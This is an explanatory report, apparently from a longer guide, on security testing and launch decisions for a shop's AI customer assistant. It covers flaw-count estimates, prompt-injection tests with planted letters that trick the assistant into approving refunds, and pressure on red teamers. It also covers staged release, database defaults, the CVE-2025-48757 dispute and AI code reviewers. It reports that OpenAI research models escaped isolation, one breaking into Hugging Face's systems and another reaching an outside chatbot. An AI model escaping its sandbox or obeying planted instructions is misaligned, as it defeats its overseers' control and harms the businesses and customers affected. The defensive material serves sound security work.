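Undiscovered flaws will probably remain after the shop has fixed every reported one. If two people have tested the same copy independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, notes that engineers have also applied it to software inspections.

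Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer has found six of the first one's 12, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all flaws, then their 10 are half of the total:

N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the two have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain unfound.

This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The small-sample version of the formula gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 flaws in total, with a standard error of about three, so the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about nine. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, which is more than most small companies will pay for.

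The estimate is also likely to be too low. It assumes that the second reviewer is just as likely to find a flaw the first one missed as a flaw the first one found. In practice, both tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones, so their lists overlap too much. Suppose there are really 40 flaws. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each finds 8 + 3 = 11 flaws, and 6.7 are on both lists. The formula gives

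11 × 11 / 6.7 ≈ 18.

The reviewers have found about 15 flaws between them, so the shop would expect a total of about 18 when there are actually 25. Reviewers who share tips during the test also inflate the overlap. If neither reviewer knows anything about prompt injection, the estimate leaves out prompt injection flaws altogether.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If two reports describe the same flaw in different words and the shop counts it twice, the overlap drops to five and the estimate rises to 24. False alarms also raise the estimate. In the simplest case, where one list is complete and correct and only 80% of the other is real, the formula gives a total 25% too high. Someone therefore has to confirm every flaw and match the lists before calculating the estimate. The method also requires the number of flaws each reviewer found alone and the number both found (*Estimating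 the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017), so the reviewers must hand in separate lists.

Companies can use such estimates to decide whether to continue an inspection. A high estimate is a good reason to keep testing if someone has checked the matching, but a low estimate is a weak reason to stop.

### When every attack fails

Attacks on the model need a different calculation, because the shop wants to know how often they work. Suppose the testers send 300 planted letters and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

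(1 − p)^300.

If about 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the attack's success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a success rate just under 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in that many attempts is 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

A success rate of 1% can still be dangerous. An attacker who sent 100 letters would have a 63% chance of at least one success, the same chance as with 1,000 attempts against the 99.9% filter discussed earlier.

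The 1% limit also applies only to letters like those in the test. It assumes 300 independent attempts drawn at random from the attacks the shop will face, and nobody can draw such a sample. If the testers wrote ten letters and sent each one 30 times, they may have as few as ten independent results. In that worst case, where a given letter always works or always fails, the upper limit rises to 26%. A real attacker will pick the most promising letter and improve it after each failure. The AI company may also update its model after the test, and the new version may respond differently.

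### When managers don't want the findings

Testing achieves little if managers ignore what the testers find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Five were in-house red teamers, five were university researchers and two worked for outside testing firms. The others were three engineers who also did red teaming, a product manager and a risk expert. More than half had less than a year's experience. Most tests involved getting models to produce harmful content, and the study excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users.

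Eleven participants described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. Ren and colleagues call the usual reaction "organisational resistance". A tester at an outside firm recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that their team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

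Another outside tester worked on weather-forecasting software. Managers at first liked his team's fake disaster reports and considered using them to promote the product on social media. Then the team got into the back end and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw because it was in the system's architecture.

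Organisational inertia leads testers to work in ways that uncover few flaws. One participant thought that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws where the developers already have defences. Another participant's manager told the team to avoid any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have defended against it. That assumption was risky because published attacks are the easiest for an attacker to find.

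In the third pattern, which the researchers call organisational mediocracy, organisations do just enough to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would not be the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The risk expert got a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them, a test that finds only the harms on the list.

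Red teams also tended to have little power. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no psychological support to testers who had to look at disturbing material. At one company, managers gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women.

Only a few people described direct pressure from managers, so the study shows that this happens but not how often. The situation may differ in other countries. Testers may also find it easier to defend a finding about a missing authorisation check than one about harmful content, because they can prove the check is missing, while people disagree about what counts as harmful. But the attack on the weather software was a conventional break-in, and the managers still stopped it. The two testers who described the strongest pressure both worked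 for outside firms, so hiring contractors doesn't guarantee independence.

Majumdar and colleagues also criticise late testing, arguing that a company that tests only what it has already built misses the chance to question its assumptions. They want red teaming at seven stages of a product's life, from deciding whether it needs AI to retiring it. They offer no experiment showing that this works better, but the interviews suggest that managers have less reason to resist a finding while the design is still easy to change.

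### Giving testers enough standing

Ren and colleagues recommend involving testers throughout development, bringing in users and other outsiders, and getting support from leaders. They did not test these remedies. At the furniture shop, a few written rules would help:

- The testers send their report to the person who approves the launch at the same time as to the product manager.
- Nobody may soften or remove a finding, but anyone who disagrees can add a reply.
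- Anyone who stops a test early has to give a reason, which goes into the report.
- The contractors' fee doesn't depend on the result, and it includes the retest.
- The schedule sets aside time for repairs before anyone knows what the testers will find.

A demonstration also helps, because a product manager who has seen the test copy approve a refund for a sofa that nobody returned will find it harder to dismiss the risk as theoretical.

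Outside testers should get their access rights in writing too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) sets rules for four outside organisations on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

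### Who can block the launch

At a launch gate, a named person must approve the release based on stated evidence. At the shop, the finance director would be a better choice than the product manager, because losses from bad refunds would appear in the accounts. The product manager has a deadline to meet, so they shouldn't be the approver. The security engineer should be able to block the launch, and only the managing director should be able to overrule the engineer, which must be done in writing.

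Security experts at some companies can only give advice. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. An advisory role like this works best if leaders have to explain any rejection to someone more senior.

The shop should set its conditions before the test results arrive, when nobody yet knows which ones will be inconvenient:

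| Evidence | Condition for launch |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Every route has a tested control or a signed acceptance of the risk |
| Permission tests | No customer can read or change another customer's records |
| Refund tests | The tool rejects improper refunds even when a tester calls it directly |
| Retest | The person who found each serious flaw has confirmed its repair |
| Emergency drill | Staff can switch off refunds within ten minutes without the developer |

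A missing result counts as a failure, so a team can't pass by testing nothing. The table has no condition for the model's own success rate because the refund tool must stay secure even if the model obeys every planted letter.

In aviation and nuclear power, companies assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or reactors. The shop's argument could fit on one page, as long as it includes the facts that would prove it wrong.

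Sometimes the finance director will approve a release with a known flaw, such as an unfinished daily limit on messages. The exception should list an owner, a temporary protection such as a low spending cap, and an end date 30 days after launch. On that date, the chat should switch off automatically unless the finance director has signed a renewal. If the end date triggers only a reminder, people can ignore it and the exception may become permanent. The exception should also end early if the team changes the part it covers, for example by moving to a more expensive model.

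### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the life of the company's most advanced models into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before entering each new stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Before staff use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, OpenAI tests how it behaves, partly by replaying records of past coding work. It treats this move out of isolation as a large change in risk. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, re-examines the alerts from staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable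 models.

This is the company's own description, and it doesn't show how often a review has stopped a model. OpenAI tightened its requirements after one of its research models escaped isolation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The shop's staff stage could also carry risk. Employees are less likely than strangers to attack the assistant, but a version for staff may have access to more data.

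### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from flaws that the testers missed. The shop might use these stages, with invented figures:

| Stage | Users | Cap on all refunds per day | Largest refund loss if nobody notices for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 employees, with test money | £0 | £0 |
| 2 | 200 customers | £200 | £600 |
| 3 | 2,000 customers | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| 4 | All 20,000 customers | £5,000 | £15,000 |

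The refund tool has to enforce the daily cap, and access to customers' data needs a similar limit. Hiding the chat button from most customers doesn't protect their data if the assistant's database account can still read all 20,000 records in stage 2.

An early stage with no incidents doesn't prove much. If 300 chats pass without an incident, the true rate could still be almost 1%, by the same calculation as for the planted letters. At 2,000 chats a day, that would mean nearly 20 incidents daily. An attacker may also wait for the later stages, when there is more to steal.

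The loss at any stage depends on how quickly someone can stop the system. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Its control system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The shop's emergency drill should measure the time from the first improper refund until someone switches refunds off.

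### What a delay is worth

The added cost of repairing a flaw after release must vary widely. Moltbook's team added missing database rules within hours of the first warning, but separating customers' letters from the shop's refund tool could take weeks if the developers have built everything else around the current design. Advocates of early testing often claim that late repairs cost many times more. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) puts the cost of repair after release at 100 times the original cost for a mistake in the requirements and 60 times for one in the design, but it gives no data for either figure.

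The shop can make a better comparison with its own estimates. Suppose each week of delay costs £4,000 in savings that the assistant would have brought. After the first round of tests, there is a 30% chance that a serious flaw remains, and another week of repairs and retesting would cut this to 10%. If such a flaw has a 25% chance of leading to a breach that costs £200,000, the extra week saves an average of

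(0.30 − 0.10) × 0.25 × £200,000 = £10,000.

The one-week delay is worthwhile. A second week that cut the chance from 10% to 8% would save only £1,000, so the shop should launch after the first.

All these figures are guesses, and the 25% is the hardest to estimate. The first week pays for itself if the true figure is above 10%. Counting harm to customers as well would justify a longer delay.

The shop could also launch on the planned date with the refund tool switched off and the letters kept away from the model. The assistant would answer questions about orders and deliveries, and clerks would keep handling refunds. The shop could add each missing part once that part had passed its tests. Even this smaller version would have to pass the permission tests before launch, because it reads customers' orders.

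## Using safe defaults and AI reviewers where experts are scarce

The furniture shop's launch needs 110 hours of security work, and many smaller teams have nobody who could do any of it. Such a team can manage with less expertise if its tools restrict access by default, so that exposing data takes a deliberate step. It can also use AI to search its code for flaws and propose fixes.

### Closing new tables by default

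Supabase used to connect every new table to its Data API, the interface that web pages query. Anyone on the internet could then read, add, change and delete rows unless row-level security rules stopped them. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could do all of this to its data.

Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) describes a new default in which new tables start without API access permissions. A developer has to grant these separately to visitors, logged-in users and the site's own server. Supabase began making this the default for new projects on 30 May 2026 and set 30 October as the date for existing ones.

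Row-level security works as before. The grant controls whether a type of user can reach the table, and the row rules control which rows that user gets. The shop would grant logged-in customers read access to its orders table, switch on row-level security, and add a rule that lets each customer read only their own orders.

When Supabase started, a person reviewed each database change and switched on the row-level security rules. Now agents and scripts also create tables, often with nobody checking. Under the old default, a forgotten rule left the table open while the page still worked, so nobody had a reason to look. The new default produces an error if someone forgets a grant.

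The error message names the missing permission and includes the command that grants it, so a coding agent can correct its own mistake. But an agent trying only to get the page working could grant access to every visitor and skip the row rules, leaving the table as open as before.

Existing tables keep their permissions, so the change does not close any of the databases that UpGuard found open in September. Companies with older projects have to review their existing tables themselves, though Supabase's Security Advisor lists the ones worth checking.

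### Lovable's checks before publication

Lovable has scanned apps automatically before publication since June 2026. According to Lovable (2026), the scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for common problems such as missing row-level security. It does not search the app's code for logic flaws. A deeper AI review does this in two to four minutes, but users can publish without it.

Lovable's current documentation lists three automatic checks, all free to run. They cover the database's access rules and settings, tools that the app offers to AI assistants without a sign-in, and packages with known vulnerabilities. Lovable warns that the checks can't replace a full security review and that users remain responsible for their app's security.

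Most users can publish an app even if the scan reports a critical problem. Administrators on business plans can block this, but the block is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. Automatic repair is also optional. People who don't understand a warning are the most likely to dismiss it, so the block would do more good if it were on by default for everyone, with an override for false alarms.

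### The dispute over CVE-2025-48757

Lovable introduced an earlier scan in April 2025, during an argument about who has to protect the data in its customers' apps. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) gives the critics' account. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

On 20 March 2025, Palmer altered a request sent by Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and received its whole table of users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same change on the homepages of 1,645 Lovable projects, and it worked on 170. They told Lovable the next day, and on 29 May they published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

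Palmer says the April scan checked only whether a table had any row-level security rule, not whether the rule was right. On 24 May he went back to Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained. The rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he deleted the part of the request that identified the user, he could read everything and add a record marked "paid" without paying.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) marks the entry as disputed because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

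Lovable can reasonably argue that its customers are responsible for security. Only the customer knows which data should be public, and Albergotti (2025) notes in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that responsibility for security has always fallen on online services rather than on the tools used to build them. But he reports that in April 2025 Lovable told users their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" and that it would help even people who knew nothing about security. A customer who believed that had little reason to check the database. Albergotti would accept a plain disclaimer, but not one combined with such a promise.

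Lovable's choice of architecture also weakens its case. Alex Stamos, then security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that a web app should normally keep users from accessing the database directly and use its own server to control what data they receive. He thought the odds of getting direct access right were extremely low. Lovable's customers did not choose that design, and many would not have known there was an alternative.

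The platform is therefore to blame when a table is open that nobody asked to open, and the customer is to blame when they knowingly publish private data. Many customers fall between these cases because they clicked through a warning they did not understand. The distinction matters little to the shop in practice, because its own customers would hold it responsible for a leak either way.

### Flaws that depend on intent

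A default works well for preventing unsafe settings that almost nobody would choose on purpose, but badly when the right setting depends on the product.

| Flaw | What a default or simple check can do | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A new table is open to everyone | Start every table closed | A decision to open it |
| A package has a known vulnerability | Warn about it or install the update | A check that the app still works |
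| A rule lets everyone read a table | Flag the rule | Whether the table is meant to be public |
| A rule admits the wrong users | Very little | Who the right users are |
| Repeated refunds get round the £200 limit | Nothing | What the limit is for |

TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* describes an education app that exposed more than 18,000 user records. The researcher Taimur Khan found that the app's access rule blocked logged-in users and admitted everyone else. A check that only confirmed a rule existed would have passed this app, but a person who tried the site with and without a login would probably have noticed the problem.

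Sometimes even specialists can't recognise a flaw without knowing what the company intended. Lovable originally let any user read the source code and chat history of public projects, then removed that access during 2025. A change in February 2026 accidentally restored it. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that several researchers reported the problem, the first on 22 February. The people at HackerOne who sorted these reports closed them all, because Lovable's documents still described the access as intended. A researcher went public on 20 April, and Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours.

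The same behaviour was a feature in 2024 and a flaw in 2026. An automatic scanner using the same outdated documents could have made the same mistake.

### AI that looks for flaws

AI reviewers can catch some flaws that fixed checks miss, because they can infer what code is supposed to do. For example, CodeWall's agent found the SQL injection in Lilli that a conventional scanner had missed.

Anthropic sells a reviewer called Claude Security to companies on its Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the reviewer reads up to eight code repositories, writes a threat model, scans the code and re-examines its findings before reporting them. It scans again when developers change the code. Users can correct the threat model, and often need to, because the code does not show how the company has deployed it or which risks the company has accepted.

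OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, also starts from a threat model that users can edit. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the tool tries to reproduce each vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it. It then proposes a fix but does not apply it automatically.

Both tools can find missing authorisation checks. OpenAI reports in *Codex Security now in research preview* that, during early internal use, its tool found a critical authentication flaw affecting the separation between customers. Anthropic's model found a flaw in Supabase's AI features by inferring what the code was meant to do. Supabase's web page switched off data sharing for certain organisations with sensitive health projects, but the server did not apply the same rule. The browser code showed what Supabase intended, so the model could tell that the server was wrong. If neither part had contained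 the rule, a reviewer would have had much less evidence of the flaw.

#### False alarms and missed flaws

The largest published set of results comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities. By May 2026, *Project Glasswing* had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those.

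| Result of the human check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

About one in ten was a false alarm, which is low enough for the tool to be useful. But more than a third were either false or less serious than the model rated them, so a team that fixed everything in the order of the model's ratings would spend time on the wrong flaws. Shostack + Friends Blog calculates a much lower accuracy, about 17%, by dividing the roughly 3,900 serious flaws Anthropic expects by all 23,019 findings, but this counts every milder flaw as false.

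OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity issues. That is fewer than ten per thousand commits, which most teams could manage. OpenAI also says that false positives fell by more than half during the trial, but that could mean a fall from 60% to 25% or from 10% to 4%.

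None of these figures measures a tool's detection rate, the share of existing flaws it finds. Even if nine in ten of the flaws a tool reports are real, it could still miss most of the flaws in a product. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized Anthropic in June for withholding details and rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

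The shop can estimate what share of flaws the AI reviewer finds in the shop's own product by giving it the test copy with planted flaws. The planted flaws should be new, since published ones may have been in the model's training data. Anthropic notes that two scans of the same code can give different results, so the shop should run several. It shouldn't use the overlap between scans to estimate how many flaws remain, because scans by the same tool probably miss the same flaws.

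### The time needed to act on findings

Finding flaws is now often quicker than fixing them. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* reports that Anthropic disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers in roughly a month. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, in two weeks on average, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. That average covers only the patched flaws, so the final average will probably be longer.

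VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* reports that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project. Anthropic says independent human review is the slowest step.

A company that scans its own code doesn't have to find an outside maintainer, but it still has to check, repair and retest. Suppose the shop's AI reviewer reports 40 findings and someone needs half an hour to check each. That takes 20 hours, the same time the shop had budgeted for reading the code by hand. If 36 are real and each takes two hours to repair, the developers need another 72 hours. The scan may find more problems than a person would have, but it doesn't help the shop meet its launch date. The security engineer is the best person to check the findings, but is free only after launch.

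The scan's price is probably a smaller worry. Anthropic charges only for the model's computing use and lets customers set a spending limit. The total depends on the size of the code and how often it changes, so the shop should scan the refund service first and see what that costs.

Experienced teams may save more time. In *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* (Zorz, 2026), Frederic Bull, security officer at the software company Gremlin, said his team had handled about nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff. This is one company's account, and the figure does not measure how well the team handled them. Bull also said hiring now favours people with enough experience to notice when an AI's confident-sounding answer is wrong.

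### Repairs written by AI

AI can also write the repairs, but it seems to do worse on flaws that involve a language model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a model's output or actions. They then had five repair agents, each running on four models, try to fix these flaws and others for comparison.

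The agents' success rate on the first attempt was on average 10.8% lower for these flaws than for conventional ones. They had the most trouble with three kinds, in which the model writes a database query, chooses an action, or produces text that a page displays unsafely. Sixteen of the 20 combinations of agent and model repaired no flaws of at least one of these kinds. There were only four to seven flaws of each kind, so chance explains some of these failures. An agent that repaired 30% of such flaws would still repair none in a set of four about 24% of the time.

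In the failure analysis, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. On the shop's platform, an agent might stop planted letters from causing refunds by rejecting every refund request that mentions a letter. This would block the attack, but it would also deny refunds to honest customers with broken chairs if they mentioned a letter. The shop therefore needs to run both kinds of test on any repair to the refund tool. The study used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones may do better.

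### What a proof can rule out

A mathematical proof that a specific flaw is absent gives stronger assurance than a scan that fails to find it. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step.

Unlike a test, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. For example, a proof might show that a particular program built with a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs or every other program built with that library.

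Using a library with such a proof gives the shop one less component to worry about. But a proof can establish only the property that someone wrote down. For example, a proof that no single refund exceeds £200 would not stop a customer from claiming several refunds.

### Developers who leave security until later

AI makes software easier to review, but it also increases the amount of software that needs review. Axios reports that employees with no training in engineering or security can now publish internal tools, often without their company's oversight. Search engines index many of these tools, so strangers may find them by accident.

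Trained developers also tend to leave security until later when they work with AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026. In sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers interviewed each engineer about security and AI assistants, then watched them think aloud while completing a security-relevant coding task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

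None of the participants put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. They tended to think about security during code review, when they were under more time pressure. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. Some had invented their own precautions, such as restricting what an agent could do, keeping a template for security prompts, or asking the AI at the end whether any security concerns remained.

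The missing requirements are more striking because the interview had just reminded everyone of security. But the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the omission. Students in the password experiments had no AI assistant, and they also left out protection when nobody asked for it. Bappy and colleagues found that experience before or after the arrival of AI did not reliably predict how well participants did, but with 15 people in three groups, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

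A team can correct for this with another default, automatically giving its coding agent a standard list of security requirements so that nobody has to remember to type them. Such a list cut scanner findings by about a third in Andročec's experiment.

Developers discuss these risks in public. In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News, and found 383 that raised security, privacy or trust concerns. The comments date from June 2021 to March 2025. The concerns fall into four areas: public training data, insecure code suggestions, licensing, and falling trust combined with overdependence on AI.

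The 383 comments are a poor measure of how many developers worry. On Reddit, which supplied half of them, the researchers kept only comments containing search terms that had worked well on the other two sites, such as "leak" and "insecure". A comment saying that Copilot had let one customer see another's invoices might contain none of those terms and be left out. The comments also come from people who chose to post, and nearly all predate agents that build whole applications.

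### Deciding who may see what

A company still needs a person to decide who may see and change its data. This takes knowledge of the business more than of security, so the shop's product manager can do most of it with someone from customer service. They might start with a table like this one:

| Data | Visitor | Logged-in customer | Clerk | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Read | Read | Read | Read |
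| Text of reviews | Read | Read all, edit own | Read and hide | Read |
| Reviewers' email addresses | None | Own only | Read | None |
| Orders | None | Own only | Read | Current customer's only |
| Complaint letters | None | Own only | Read | Three checked fields only |
| Stored prompts | None | None | None | Read |

A coding agent can turn most of these cells into database rules and write a test for each one. The team can then run the tests before every release. An AI reviewer can also use the table, since it records the intended behavior, which may not be clear from the code.

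A model could also draft the table from the existing code, but the draft would describe what the site does now, which may be wrong. The model can flag awkward cases for the shop to decide. For instance, someone who is sent a wardrobe as a gift needs to see the delivery date but perhaps not the price.

The shop still needs an experienced security specialist to find ways around the table's rules. For example, a clerk who files letters by order number can put a stranger's text in a customer's file without breaking any of them. The specialist should also judge which AI findings matter, check repairs to anything the model controls, and attack the refund tool. Safe defaults and AI review could save the most time on two tasks in the shop's inventory, the 16 hours of database tests and the 20 hours of code reading. The 40 hours of prompt injection testing are harder to cut, because someone has to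 see how the running assistant responds.
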